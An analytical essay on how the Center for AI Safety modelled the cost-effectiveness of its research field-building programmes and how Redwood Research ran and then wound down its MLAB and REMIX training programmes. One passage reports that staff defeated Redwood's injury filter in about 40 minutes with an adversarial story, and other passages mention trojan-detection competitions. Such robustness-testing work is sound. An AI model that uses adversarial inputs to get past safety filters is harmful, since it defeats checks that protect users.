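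CAIS weighted research hours by who did the work and by topic. It counted an hour of a professor's research as ten hours of a scientist's, and an hour from an engineer or a PhD student as a tenth of a scientist's hour. New PhD graduates got an average weight of about 0.67 because they might become professors, scientists, engineers or none of these. Research on trojans (hidden backdoors) counted for ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness, and research on power aversion, which aims to stop AI systems from seeking power, counted for a hundred times as much. CAIS gave some topics a weight of zero because it thought they had little to do with safety.

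The formula for one participant is:

QARYs = s × a × ∫ h(t) · r(t) · p(t) · d(t) · k(t) dt, with t running from 0 to 60 years

- s is the "scientist-equivalence" of the participant's job. The chance of becoming a researcher enters here, so a student with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and no chance of any other research job, has an s of 0.02.
- a is ability, where 1 is the average for the research community.
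- h(t) is the share of a full research year that the person works in year t.
- r(t) is the relevance of the topic.
- p(t) is productivity compared with the person's peak.
- d(t) is the discount for research that happens later.
- k(t) is the probability that the person still works in AI.

CAIS calculated this twice for each kind of participant, once with the programme and once without it. The benefit is the difference between the two results multiplied by the number of participants, and the programme's cost-effectiveness is that benefit divided by its cost in millions of dollars. *Parameters*, a guide to the model's input files, gives a simplified example in which students who take a PhD go on to work on topics with a weight of 2 if the programme runs and 1 if it does not.

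CAIS chose to measure its programmes in research years rather than by how far each one reduces the risk of a catastrophe, because one can count researchers and look up what they study, but nobody has a reliable way to convert research into lower risk. The drawback is that the measure gives value only to research, and CAIS acknowledged that the work of politicians, lobbyists and military leaders counts for nothing. Its later course for people with no technical background would therefore score close to zero, however well it taught them.

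### ML Safety Scholars, step by step

CAIS built each estimate by adding assumptions one at a time, so readers can follow a single programme through the model. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* lists a budget of $330,000 for ML Safety Scholars, the 2022 summer course. All but about $5,000 of that depends on the number of students. The input files put the cost per student at about $5,900, which is a $4,500 stipend plus a seventh of $10,000. The $10,000 is presumably for a teaching assistant for each group of seven students. The budget therefore covers about 55 students, slightly fewer than the 63 who graduated.

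The estimate starts by assuming that each student has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, starting work in two years and continuing until year 60. It also assumes that the programme leads those who become scientists to study adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant. Each student then adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, and 55 students add 64.

CAIS next replaced the 2% with separate chances of seriously pursuing safety research, entering a leading PhD programme and finding a good research job. It also added the weights for professors, engineers and PhD students. These changes raised the total to 90. Adjusting for ability and a realistic mix of topics raised it to 340. The students' estimated ability was slightly below average, at about 0.9, so all of that increase came from the topics.

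The final step adjusted for lower productivity early in a career, people leaving AI, and the lower value of later research. It cut the total from 340 to 6.4 QARYs. At a cost of $330,000, that is 19 QARYs per million dollars, or about $52,000 per QARY. The benefit per student is roughly six weeks of an average scientist's time.

### The ranking

CAIS applied the same steps to three other student programmes. The first was the Atlas Fellowship, which gave selected high school students a scholarship and ten days of teaching, mainly about clear thinking, with some AI safety. The second was a university group, a composite of several expensive, active groups at top universities. The third was undergraduate stipends, which were CAIS's student research scholarships.

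The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers three programmes for working researchers. The Trojan Detection Challenge was a competition with about $50,000 in prizes. The other two were a social event and a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The workshop spent about $100,000 of its $110,000 on awards, some of them for authors who added an analysis of existential risk to their papers. CAIS also modelled two programmes it had not run, a prize for work on power aversion and a workshop with $75,000 less in awards than the NeurIPS one.

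CAIS's baselines were the cost of paying one scientist for a year, or one PhD student for five years, to work on trojans instead of something irrelevant to safety.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Power aversion prize (hypothetical) | $50,000 | 490 | 9,900 |
| Cheaper NeurIPS workshop (hypothetical) | $35,000 | 250 | 7,000 |
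| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Baseline: scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| University group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |

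On these figures, a social event that cost $5,200 did almost twice as much good as a scientist who cost $500,000. But a conference has a limited number of people to invite, so spending a million dollars on socials would produce far fewer than 29,000 QARYs. CAIS did not conclude that it should put all its money into socials.

When a reader asked how a single scientist could produce 84 years of research in one year, the modellers explained that they had assumed a scientist ten times as able as the average, working on a topic ten times as relevant as adversarial robustness. Multiplying the two gives 100, which small reductions for timing and productivity lower to 84. The PhD student also starts from 100 per year, but is only about half as productive as at their peak and counts for a tenth as much as a scientist.

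The baselines get a generous allowance for ability, but CAIS's assumptions about lasting influence put them at a disadvantage. CAIS assumed that a funded scientist drops the topic as soon as the money runs out, while people who enter a competition or attend a social do slightly more relevant research for decades. It is odd to assume that a year's work on a subject has less lasting influence than a visit to a social. If the scientist had even a one-in-ten chance of staying with trojans, that could add as many as 36 QARYs to the 84, though this would not change the order of the table much.

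### What moves the numbers

CAIS estimated that the stipends achieve about 18 times as much per dollar as ML Safety Scholars. They cost about $2,000 per student, a third as much as the Scholars programme, which accounts for a factor of three. The remaining factor of six comes from the greater benefit per student. CAIS thought the stipend students were more likely to become researchers and that the stipends would do more to change what they studied.

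The estimate depends on how much the stipend changed students' later work. Students with a research project are plausibly more likely to become researchers, but many of them would probably have done so anyway. CAIS in effect assumed that $2,000 changed students' later work more than a whole course on the subject. That could be true, since a summer of real research may do more than lectures to settle a student's interests. It could also be quite wrong if most of the students would have done the project without the money. CAIS could have checked by comparing what students from the two programmes went on to do, but it does not appear to have published such a comparison.

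#### The value of a later year

CAIS assumed that the value of research falls by 20% for each year it is delayed. It argued that new research fields often grow exponentially, and that an extra person has far more influence in a field of three than in one of 300. If mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, had begun a year earlier, the field might now have 20% more researchers. CAIS thought even 30% was plausible.

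The table below shows the effect of the discount alone, leaving out ability, topic, productivity and the chance of leaving AI. It expresses whole careers in years of present-day research. The later career begins in eight years, about when an undergraduate now entering the third year of university would finish a PhD.

| Annual discount | Career that starts now | Career that starts in eight years | Ratio |
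|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 52 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 9.5 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 4.5 | 0.75 | 6 |
| 30% | 2.8 | 0.16 | 17 |

At CAIS's discount rate, everything that a student will do in a 52-year career is worth nine months of work today. Discounting lowers the estimates for all student programmes, so changing the rate has little effect on their order, except that the university group does better at high rates because some of its members are already PhD students. The comparison between students and professionals depends much more on the rate. Someone who expects research to become more valuable, because better AI models will be available to study, would use a negative rate. CAIS found that undergraduate stipends beat every other programme, including the social, if the rate is low enough.

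CAIS rejected that view because language models already showed some deception and power-seeking, and because benchmarks would still be useful even if the design of AI systems changed. Both are fair points, but CAIS specializes in benchmarks, so its choice of discount rate depends partly on its confidence in its own kind of research.

#### The weight of a topic

The choice of topic has an even larger effect. The hypothetical power aversion prize matches the Trojan Detection Challenge, except that it offers $15,000 less in awards and covers a topic that CAIS considered ten times as important. Its estimated benefit is 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the challenge. CAIS warned that a programme's estimated benefit could differ a thousandfold between two plausible views about which topics matter.

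These figures assume only tiny changes in what participants research. For the Trojan Detection Challenge, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) assumed that the scientists, professors and PhD students already spent half of their research on trojans, with a weight of 10, and half on topics with a weight of 0.1, for an average of 5.05. It then assumed that the competition moved 2% of their later research to trojans. Half of that 2% would have been on trojans anyway, so the average rises only to 5.15. This shift is too small to notice by watching the participants, but across some 200 people and many years it adds up to a respectable total.

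The estimate for the social is more fragile. A reader who went through the code found that the benefit came from a 25% increase in the average relevance of attendees' research, from 0.206 to 0.2574, which seemed a lot for one social event. The increase is the sum of two terms, 0.2 × 3 and 0.2 × 100, averaged over 400 people. The second term most likely means a one-in-five chance that one attendee would switch to a topic with a weight of 100, judging by how the modellers explained a similar calculation for the workshop. That term accounts for 97% of the benefit. Without it, the social would produce about 850 QARYs per million dollars instead of 29,000, and would rank below the workshop.

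The same reader pointed out that the model's average was about 312 attendees, not 400, and calculated that the average attendee supposedly added half a QARY. CAIS had counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The reader asked whether the organizers knew of an especially valuable collaboration that began there, which would have helped explain the figure, but CAIS does not seem to have replied.

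### Where the inputs came from

The figures for budgets and stipends were largely factual, and CAIS had rough counts of participants. For nearly all the other inputs, it asked people with experience of each programme for their estimates, then adjusted the answers to make them consistent with one another and with its staff's views. CAIS said that most of the assumptions came from "a short moment of thought". The organizers of the Atlas Fellowship were too busy to discuss the assumptions about their programme, which ranked last even though CAIS had therefore chosen optimistic values where it was very unsure.

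The Center for AI Safety's *Documentation of parameter values for CAIS's cost-benefit models* lists every input and includes a "Tricky Concept Dictionary" for the most disputed ones. But a list of inputs doesn't necessarily explain why their values are credible. One commenter asked which of the important inputs came from evidence, such as feedback surveys, and which from CAIS's own opinions. Another asked how CAIS had estimated the number of researchers whom the NeurIPS events would win over to safety topics.

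The modellers used the NeurIPS workshop, which received about 107 papers, as an example. People who knew the workshop expected it to lead to 0.05 papers on topics with a weight of 100, 0.25 on topics with a weight of 10, and six on less relevant topics, about 30% of which would not have existed otherwise. Spread over 107 papers, this raises the average relevance by about 0.09. More than half of the increase comes from the 1-in-20 chance of a paper on a topic with a weight of 100.

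In the same answer, the modellers wrote that, without the workshop, about 3% of the papers would have had a weight of 100 and 30% a weight of 10. Those two groups alone would bring the average weight to 6, but the modellers gave it as 3.41. Either one of the numbers is wrong or the explanation leaves out a step.

They also argued that the guesses about topics hardly affected the ranking of the professional programmes. The programmes' effects on topics differed only by a factor of about two, while the cost per participant differed by a factor of 20 and the average seniority of participants by a factor of seven. The commenter was not persuaded, because the ranking would change if workshops won over a hundred times as many people as socials. The commenter was right, since the factor of two was one of the guesses. The commenter also thought that such a model could help an organization turn its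 intuitions into decisions, but that outsiders would learn little from it beyond what those intuitions were.

#### The tenfold scientist

Another reader searched the public code for the assumption that the funded scientist was ten times as able as average. Every ability value in the input files was 1, as was the average ability the code printed for each model. The reader asked where the tenfold difference came from, and CAIS does not appear to have answered.

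The published result of 84 QARYs for the scientist must include the factor of ten, because without it the result would be 8.4. Somebody probably applied the factor in a script outside the input files. It affects one of the main comparisons, since an average scientist would produce 17 QARYs per million dollars, slightly fewer than ML Safety Scholars at 19. CAIS's conclusion that the course was much worse than paying for research directly therefore depends on finding and hiring a scientist ten times better than average.

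CAIS was more cautious about selecting students. It noted that researchers' records can differ enormously in hindsight, but that nobody can be nearly as confident in advance, and it gave all the students it modelled an ability between 0.9 and 1.5. Scientists who have already published provide more evidence of their ability, so some difference is justified, but it is unclear whether a factor of ten is.

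#### An outside comparison

Holton had estimated the value of AI Safety Camp, a research programme for newcomers, using records of what participants went on to do, and compared the results with CAIS's. If each new researcher cost $30,000 and contributed ten years of research, after adjusting for quality and discounting, the camp would produce 333 QARYs per million dollars. Holton thought this was similar to CAIS's figure for ML Safety Scholars.

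The two methods do not confirm each other. This estimate is about 17 times CAIS's final figure of 19, and closer to the 270 that the Scholars programme had partway through the calculation, before CAIS adjusted for ability, topic and time. Ten discounted years is also a lot to expect. At CAIS's discount rate, a 60-year career that starts today is worth only 4.5 years, so a new researcher could reach ten only by being exceptionally able or by working on a topic with a weight well above 1.

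#### Whose opinion of relevance

Because CAIS does research in-house, it had people who could judge that power aversion matters ten times as much as trojans. A programme manager with no research background could have collected the budgets and attendance figures, but making that judgement required a view about the research itself. The judgement led to the most useful practical advice in the analysis, which was to choose the subject of a prize very carefully.

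The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) scored its programmes by how far they moved people towards topics that CAIS favoured. An event that persuaded fifty researchers to take up a promising subject would have scored nothing if CAIS thought the subject irrelevant. If researchers taught only their own approach, as sceptics fear, a measure like this would not reveal the problem. CAIS published the code partly so that other organizations could choose different values. A stronger test would be to ask researchers from several rival schools to set their own weights, and then check which programmes did well under every set.

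In a footnote to *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research*, CAIS called its way of estimating changes in research topic "not a robust method". It recommended comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group. This would not have been very difficult for the workshop, because its authors' papers are mostly public and CAIS could have compared them with papers by similar researchers who submitted to other workshops at the same conference. An effect as small as the one CAIS assumed would be hard to detect among 107 papers, but the comparison could have ruled out a much larger one.

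### What CAIS did afterwards

CAIS had already replaced ML Safety Scholars when it published the models, so they could not have caused the programme's end. It did not publish an estimate for the replacement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI safety cost-effectiveness*, which hosts the code publicly, lists only the seven programmes. These do not include the computing cluster or the philosophy fellowship, two of CAIS's main projects in 2023. The published estimates therefore did not address most of the decisions that were still open in the summer of 2023.

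Some of what CAIS did later fits the ranking. It has not run another course that pays undergraduates $4,500 each, and it still offers the research scholarship. Its SafeBench competition awarded prizes for safety benchmarks that CAIS considered relevant, and programmes of that sort did well in the models.

The SafeBench prizes fit the models' results less well. They totalled $250,000, about five times the Trojan Detection Challenge's prize money, although smaller awards gave better value in the models. The larger prizes may not have been a mistake, however. By CAIS's own figures, the extra $75,000 in awards at the NeurIPS workshop brought 110 more QARYs, or almost 1,500 per million dollars. That is far better than either baseline, even though it lowers the workshop's average. In addition, Schmidt Sciences paid for the SafeBench prizes, and the money might not have been available for anything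 else.

The textbook and its accompanying course depart most clearly from CAIS's measure of success, the number of research years. CAIS put years of work into teaching people who mostly will not become technical researchers, and that work has almost no value in the models. Perhaps CAIS had decided by then that policy and public understanding mattered more. That would be a defensible change of mind, but it would mean CAIS had set aside its measure within about a year of publishing it.

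Even a perfect match between the estimates and CAIS's decisions would not show that CAIS had used the models to choose its programmes. Its staff helped set the inputs and also chose the programmes, so if they already preferred prizes to courses, both the estimates and the decisions would have favoured prizes. Better evidence would be a decision that went against what staff believed before they saw the results, or an estimate revised after a programme fell short of its forecast. One commenter asked CAIS whether it had changed its programmes because of the models or still used them, and got no visible reply. A copy of the code's public page shows only three recorded sets of changes, so CAIS probably did not replace many of its guesses with results.

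## Redwood Research's training programmes

Redwood Research started in Berkeley in 2021 with about six technical staff. Over the next two years it ran three intensive programmes for newcomers, built the last of them around its own research method, and then gave up the kind of research the method was for. Its history is therefore an unusually direct test of whether an organization's research corrects its outreach. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, published in January 2026, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt openly discussed much of this history, including what went wrong. Shlegeris was Redwood's chief technology officer in its early years, and Greenblatt joined after helping to teach its first programme.

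### The Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp

Shlegeris modelled the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) on App Academy, a coding school he had attended at 19. Most of his classmates were older, and many had already tried one career and badly wanted a better one. The students lived on the floor of an office and programmed for most of the day, and when someone got stuck on an annoying detail, somebody nearby could usually help. Shlegeris wanted the same atmosphere for people learning machine learning. He designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, one of App Academy's founders.

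Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong, organized the first MLAB, which ran from 3 to 22 January 2022. They planned to invite about 20 people and cover all their expenses. When Redwood Research announced a second bootcamp that May, it said 28 people had attended the first. Shlegeris remembered "40 participants or something" in the podcast, but the lower figure is probably right, because he was speaking years later and 40 was the number of places planned for the second bootcamp, which ran from 15 August to 2 September 2022.

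Participants had daily lectures and readings, and spent about eight hours a day on pair programming, in which two people work on the same code together. In the first week they wrote an image-recognition network layer by layer and a simple copy of parts of PyTorch, the software that most researchers use to build neural networks. In the second week they built the language models BERT and GPT-2 from scratch. The third week covered training across several processors and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Shlegeris preferred small exercises to reading papers or replicating them whole, because with exercises students find out much sooner whether they have made a mistake.

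Very little of the curriculum was about AI safety, which surprised some participants. Shlegeris thought that safety research on machine learning systems needs much the same skills as any other work on them. Redwood also published his opinion that its curriculum was "not that different" from the best one for people who wanted to work elsewhere. This fits poorly with the discipline view, because if safety researchers mostly need ordinary engineering skills, a good engineer from any technology company could teach them. Ruggeri's experience of running a coding school may then have helped as much as Redwood's research did.

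Applicants had to be strong programmers with about a year of university-level applied mathematics. They filled in a form, took online tests and talked to a staff member. Redwood strongly favoured people who wanted to work on alignment or another part of effective altruism, and it had many more applicants than places.

According to Shlegeris, Redwood had three aims of roughly equal weight. It hoped that some participants would do safety research at Redwood, that others would do it elsewhere, and that the rest would do other useful work where knowing machine learning helps. His example of the last was Beth Barnes of METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. He said about 70% of the motivation was to help people who already wanted to work on AI safety get jobs and do them better. A smaller part was to win over people who would otherwise have done something else.

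Redwood hired three participants and three teaching assistants from the first bootcamp. A fourth participant turned down an offer. About two thirds of the participants were students who could not start a job straight away, so Redwood probably made offers to four of the nine or so who could. This high rate suggests that the bootcamp worked well as a long job interview.

Its effect on the wider field is harder to judge. Shlegeris thought perhaps a majority of MLAB's participants now work on AI safety, but accepted that many would have done so anyway. The most likely exception is a young trader who had little previous contact with the field. He told the organizers he was very unlikely to switch to safety work because he would have to give up a very high salary, but he now works on safety at an AI company.

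In 2023 a commenter from ARC Evals, as METR was then called, wrote that Redwood's community building was its biggest single source of hires. Three employees and two people on trial had come that way. These are small numbers, and the commenter was socially close to Redwood's staff. The count also included people who had only applied to Redwood or worked there, so some of the benefit may have come from Redwood's reputation, which drew able people to Berkeley, rather than from its training.

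In the May announcement, Redwood said it expected the second bootcamp to include more systematic material on the interpretability of transformers, the type of network behind most language models, because staff had spent much of the time since January on their own research in that area and now had more opinions about it. Participants in the second bootcamp rated their likelihood of recommending future ones at an average of 9.2 out of 10.

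Redwood did not run a third MLAB, but other groups used its material, including ARENA and the Cambridge AI Safety Hub. The hub's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* advertised a two-week course based on MLAB.

### Competing for hires

While the bootcamps were going well, competition for staff was affecting how Redwood presented its research. Its first project was a filter to stop a language model from describing injuries when it continued fan fiction. Researchers hoped to make the filter almost perfectly reliable, as practice for preventing rare but catastrophic failures in more powerful systems. The team used adversarial training, in which people search for examples that fool a model and researchers then train the model on those examples. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix et al., 2022) describes the project and the tools that helped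 people find such examples.

Redwood's original summary of the paper made the project sound more successful than it was, and the team published a correction in September 2022. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on randomly chosen stories. A staff member using the team's own tools had also needed only about 40 minutes to write a passage in which a character's eyes explode and he dies, and the filter gave this passage a 0.10% chance of describing an injury. Redwood added a note to the original post, describing its tone as "overly positive".

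Shlegeris blamed pressure to look strong and competent. The AI company Anthropic had recently started, and Redwood was competing with it for several hires. He wanted Redwood to become the obvious place for AI safety researchers to go. He also thought Anthropic was overselling its work, and felt he had to do the same to compete. He now considers this foolish, and thinks high standards of accuracy would have attracted the people Redwood most needed.

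He was not closely involved in releasing the paper, so this is his account of the mood at Redwood, not an explanation from the people who wrote the summary. The pressure he described was to hire staff, which every research group has to do, even if it has never run a course. Still, his account is a rare admission that recruiting distorted how an organization reported its research. Redwood noticed the problem and published the correction after several people complained, most helpfully Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder.

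### The Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment

By then about half of Redwood's research was on mechanistic interpretability. Shlegeris has said he chose the field partly because it seemed to suit his strengths in mathematics, which he now thinks was a poor reason.

The team's best-known result in the field explained how a language model does one small task, continuing "Bob and Alice went to the store and Alice gave an apple to" with "Bob". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes how GPT-2 small, an early and fairly weak model, does this. The explanation involves 26 attention heads, the components that move information between words, sorted into seven groups. At the time, the researchers knew of no larger attempt to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from beginning to end.

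Redwood Research wanted many more explanations of this kind, so in late October 2022 it invited applications to the Redwood Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), in which newcomers would spend at least a month in Berkeley doing research in small groups. It expected to accept 30 to 50 people, mostly for December and January, and to pay them for their time. Applicants needed to know Python and linear algebra but did not need interpretability experience. They took commercial programming tests, then had an interview. Redwood was particularly keen on people who had done experiments in any science, and looked for what it called "rigorous curiosity", a drive to think of every way a model might be doing something and rule out the wrong ones.

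The first week resembled MLAB, with pair programming and a prepared curriculum. On Monday participants would learn Redwood's software for analysing neural networks. Over the next four days they would replicate Redwood's results on three small problems, including the one about Bob and Alice. After that, each group would choose some behaviour, usually of GPT-2 small, and try to explain it. Redwood's staff would direct the research, so participants did not need their own research plans.

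Redwood hoped to get useful findings, hire some of the participants, and practise running a large joint project in case the field ever needed one. Beginners can easily produce many unreliable claims, and checking each by hand would have taken most of the staff's time. Redwood thought it had solved this problem with a method called causal scrubbing, and planned to require it for all serious research in the programme.

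### How causal scrubbing works

An explanation of a neural network is a claim about which information each part uses, so it implies that other information does not matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests such claims by replacing everything the explanation treats as irrelevant and measuring how well the network still works.

Suppose a network takes three numbers and must determine whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher proposes that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part C does nothing useful, and part D combines the answers from A and B.

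1. Run the network on a first input, such as 5, 6, 7.
2. Find another input that the explanation treats as equivalent for part A. The input 8, 0, 4 will do, because 8 is also greater than 3.
3. Replace the output of part A with the output it gives for 8, 0, 4. If A really does nothing except check whether the first number is greater than 3, the replacement should make no difference.
4. Replace the output of part C with whatever it gives for a random input, since the explanation says that C is irrelevant.
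5. Make every other replacement that the explanation allows, all at the same time, working back from the network's answer to its inputs.
6. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the network's performance with its normal performance.

For one of its test cases, Redwood reported the result as a percentage:

performance recovered = (R − S) / (R − M)

Loss measures how wrong the network's answers are. M is the network's normal loss, S is the loss after the replacements, and R is the loss when the correct answers are shuffled at random. A perfect explanation scores 100%, and one that preserves nothing useful scores about 0%.

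The test case was a small network that judges whether a string of brackets is balanced. Redwood's explanation of how it works had three parts. The full explanation recovered only 72% of the network's performance, while two versions that each left out one part recovered 88% and 84%. More specific claims allow more replacements, so they have more chances to fail.

The results on "induction" were more troubling. When a phrase recurs in a text, language models often complete it the same way as before. Researchers believed a simple mechanism explained this, but it recovered only 35% of the performance in a two-layer model. Redwood raised the score to 86% by letting information flow through several additional routes, which made the explanation more complicated.

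A high score doesn't prove that an explanation is right. The method can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it can miss parts of a network that suppress a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply. It is also unclear how high a score has to be. One of the method's authors later regretted thinking they knew how to interpret the numbers, and wondered whether the explanations were good enough to be useful or so incomplete that they were nearly worthless.

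### Doubts before, during and after REMIX

Greenblatt says that the team had already become much more pessimistic about interpretability before REMIX started. Part of the reason was that explanations other researchers had published scored much lower than expected when the team tested them with causal scrubbing in 2022. In mostly unpublished work, Greenblatt had also tried to work out how very small language models choose between "is" and "was". He found a huge number of small rules that added to and subtracted from one another, and saw no simple way to describe the whole.

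Shlegeris's doubts about mechanistic interpretability grew during REMIX. He remembers walking around the empty classroom where he had been giving talks, during the programme's week-long holiday in December 2022, and wondering whether the work was worth so much effort. In the first half of 2023, Redwood turned to problems in which looking inside a model might have a practical advantage over only observing its behaviour, and it stopped requiring explanations that people could understand. Shlegeris later wrote that the negative results from causal scrubbing had led Redwood to abandon interpretability within a few months. He was glad of that and wished Redwood had never worked on it.

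The October call already contained several of the doubts, which makes it look less as if Redwood was hiding a loss of belief in the work from the people it recruited. Shlegeris wrote there that researchers had deliberately chosen behaviours that were easy to explain. He called this "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. He guessed that the early results on "is" and "was" were more typical of language models than the tidy result about Bob and Alice. He also admitted that Redwood decided to run REMIX partly for "more boring, capacity-building considerations", such as training people and gaining experience of large projects.

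The same call described mechanistic interpretability as one of the most promising ways to help prevent AI systems from taking over. Shlegeris still found each new example useful, but thought this might change after about ten more projects. If REMIX's groups had three or four members each, 30 to 50 people would have carried out 8 to 17 projects. By his estimate, one round of REMIX might therefore have used up most of the value in this kind of work.

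Redwood corrected its own agenda quite quickly in response to research, but too late to help the first participants in the training programme, who had already arranged to come to Berkeley. By October the findings had changed what Shlegeris wrote about the field, but Redwood still went ahead with the programme. There is no sign that Redwood changed the projects after the holiday in December. A research organization that has invited dozens of people, paid for their housing and promised them a topic will find it hard to change its mind about that topic halfway through.

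The programme's structure may also have favoured the type of research that Redwood came to doubt. Beginners with a month need small, separate problems that are likely to have an answer. Easily explained behaviours of GPT-2 small fit this description well, but the "is" and "was" problem does not. Redwood had chosen the easily explained behaviours before it planned REMIX, but recruiting gave it a reason to keep studying them.

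Participants did at least work with a demanding test of how much an explanation leaves out. An organization with no research team might have taught them only to find neat explanations. But they also spent part of their first week on a method and a software library that few people outside Redwood adopted, which is the kind of narrow training sceptics expect when researchers teach their own approach. When a reader asked for a version of causal scrubbing to use, one of Redwood's researchers suggested writing it from scratch, because Redwood's software was probably more trouble than it was worth.

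#### What the participants produced

At least two well-known papers came partly from REMIX. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be higher than 32. They credited the programme in a note on the first page, and the paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference. Variengien had also worked on the earlier Bob and Alice paper, so the project drew directly on the experience of Redwood's team.

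The other paper, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), introduced a way to search automatically for the parts of a network that matter for a task. Arthur Conmy, who had also worked on the Bob and Alice paper, was one of its authors. He and his co-authors wrote that the work would not have been possible without REMIX's support, and causal scrubbing was one of their inspirations.

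Two good papers are a reasonable output for a programme of this length, but both had an author with previous experience at Redwood, so they are weaker evidence of what the complete beginners achieved. Many researchers remain more hopeful about interpretability than Shlegeris and Greenblatt are. If they are right, REMIX trained people in a valuable field and Redwood was wrong to leave it. Even if leaving was a mistake, the change of direction is evidence that Redwood's research influenced its decisions.

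### The 2023 critique

In March 2023 an anonymous group with experience of AI safety research published a long critique of Redwood, after sending Redwood a draft for comment. Much of the critique concerned the staff's experience. Redwood's most senior machine learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which the critics considered similar to having just finished a PhD. Shlegeris had a limited background in machine learning research, and the chief executive's doctorate was in physics. Jacob Steinhardt, an assistant professor at Berkeley, and Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, had more experience but were only part-time advisers.

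The critics thought this had led to avoidable failures. Hundreds of researchers had tried for almost a decade to make models robust to adversarial examples, with little success, and the critics argued that more reading and more conversations with experts would have saved Redwood considerable time and money. They made a similar complaint about REMIX, concluding from conversations with unnamed people that many of its projects had too little mentoring and failed in predictable ways. They had also heard that Redwood planned to leave the subject within about six months, and questioned whether it should have brought in 30 to 50 junior people to work on it.

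Steinhardt replied that this way of judging research would make any ambitious programme look bad. It is easy to call a failure obvious afterwards, and people had warned him against many of the projects that became his most successful. He thought Redwood had chosen an interesting problem and handled it badly. In his view, it should have tried one hard thing at a time, and could have found out within a month or two, rather than several, that its approaches were not working. He agreed that the team had lost some time because it did not know the literature, including a few weeks stuck on a problem that other researchers already knew in another form.

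Steinhardt also defended Shlegeris as a researcher, whom he considered weaker at experiments than most people with a machine learning PhD, very strong on concepts, and overall on a par with research scientists at a leading university. Some of the critics changed their opinion of Shlegeris as a result. Steinhardt had advised Redwood and co-written the Bob and Alice paper, so he was well informed but not neutral.

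His reply did not address the complaint about mentoring at REMIX, which matters most for the discipline view. Participants did get some expert help. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher from outside Redwood, advised REMIX teams in several calls. He published a recording of one, *Mech Interp Project Advising Call*, with two participants who were studying how GPT-2 small memorizes text. But because Nanda was from outside Redwood, a programme with no research staff could have arranged the same help.

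The ratio of staff to participants also supports the critics. Redwood had between 6 and 15 researchers over those two years. With 10 researchers and 40 participants, each researcher would have had to supervise four people, and to do it well they would have had to stop most other work. In-house researchers can improve teaching only if they have time to teach, and a small team quickly runs out of that time.

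### Constellation becomes independent

Redwood's most lasting contribution to field-building may be Constellation, an office of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley. Redwood ran it for its own staff and for people from other organizations, including Open Philanthropy, MIRI and the Alignment Research Center. Participants in both bootcamps had access to this community, and those in the second could eat communal lunches with the office's regular users and go to some of their events. The commenter from ARC Evals added that the space had been very useful while that group was starting out.

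Redwood was still running Constellation when the critics wrote in March 2023. Constellation later became a separate organization, probably that year, led by Nate Thomas, who had co-founded Redwood and been its chief executive for two years. According to Redwood Research's *Nate Thomas*, he chaired Redwood's board while leading Constellation, so the two organizations remained closely connected at first. The Org's *Nate Thomas* now lists him as a former chief executive of Constellation and an adviser to it. Open Philanthropy's *Constellation general support*, on a grant that followed earlier funding in June 2023, describes Constellation as an independent research centre. It now belongs to its own nonprofit, the Constellation Institute. Neither organization seems to have publicly explained the separation.

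Constellation has also taken over much of the work of bringing new people into the field. It has run the Astra Fellowship and a visiting fellowship, and former fellows have gone on to Google DeepMind and Meta. Alex Mallen, who works at Redwood, has said that without the visiting fellowship he probably would not have got a job there, or at least not so soon.

Redwood now offers little formal training. REMIX ran only once, and Redwood has said it has no plans for another MLAB, though anyone can request the curriculum. Its researchers still supervise some newcomers through MATS, which finds and selects the trainees, and Greenblatt has published project proposals for others to take up. This work takes much less of their time than running a bootcamp.

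### Applying the five signs

Redwood's researchers taught and selected participants much more directly than CAIS's did. Shlegeris wrote the curriculum for the MLAB bootcamp with Ruggeri and gave talks at REMIX. Redwood's staff interviewed the applicants and directed the REMIX projects. Greenblatt wrote material for MLAB before he joined the research team.

Some graduates also joined Redwood's own research. Redwood hired three participants from a group of 28, and three teaching assistants. CAIS has not published comparable figures for the 63 graduates of ML Safety Scholars, although that programme was cheaper and meant for people at an earlier stage. Greenblatt became one of Redwood's leading researchers, so the bootcamp affected Redwood's research at least as much as the reverse.

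There is good but incomplete evidence that Redwood's research findings changed the content of its training programmes. Redwood planned the new interpretability material for the second bootcamp because of its own research, and announced this at the time. REMIX would not have existed in the same form without causal scrubbing. But both changes added more of what Redwood was enthusiastic about. Its negative findings came too late to change what the REMIX participants did.

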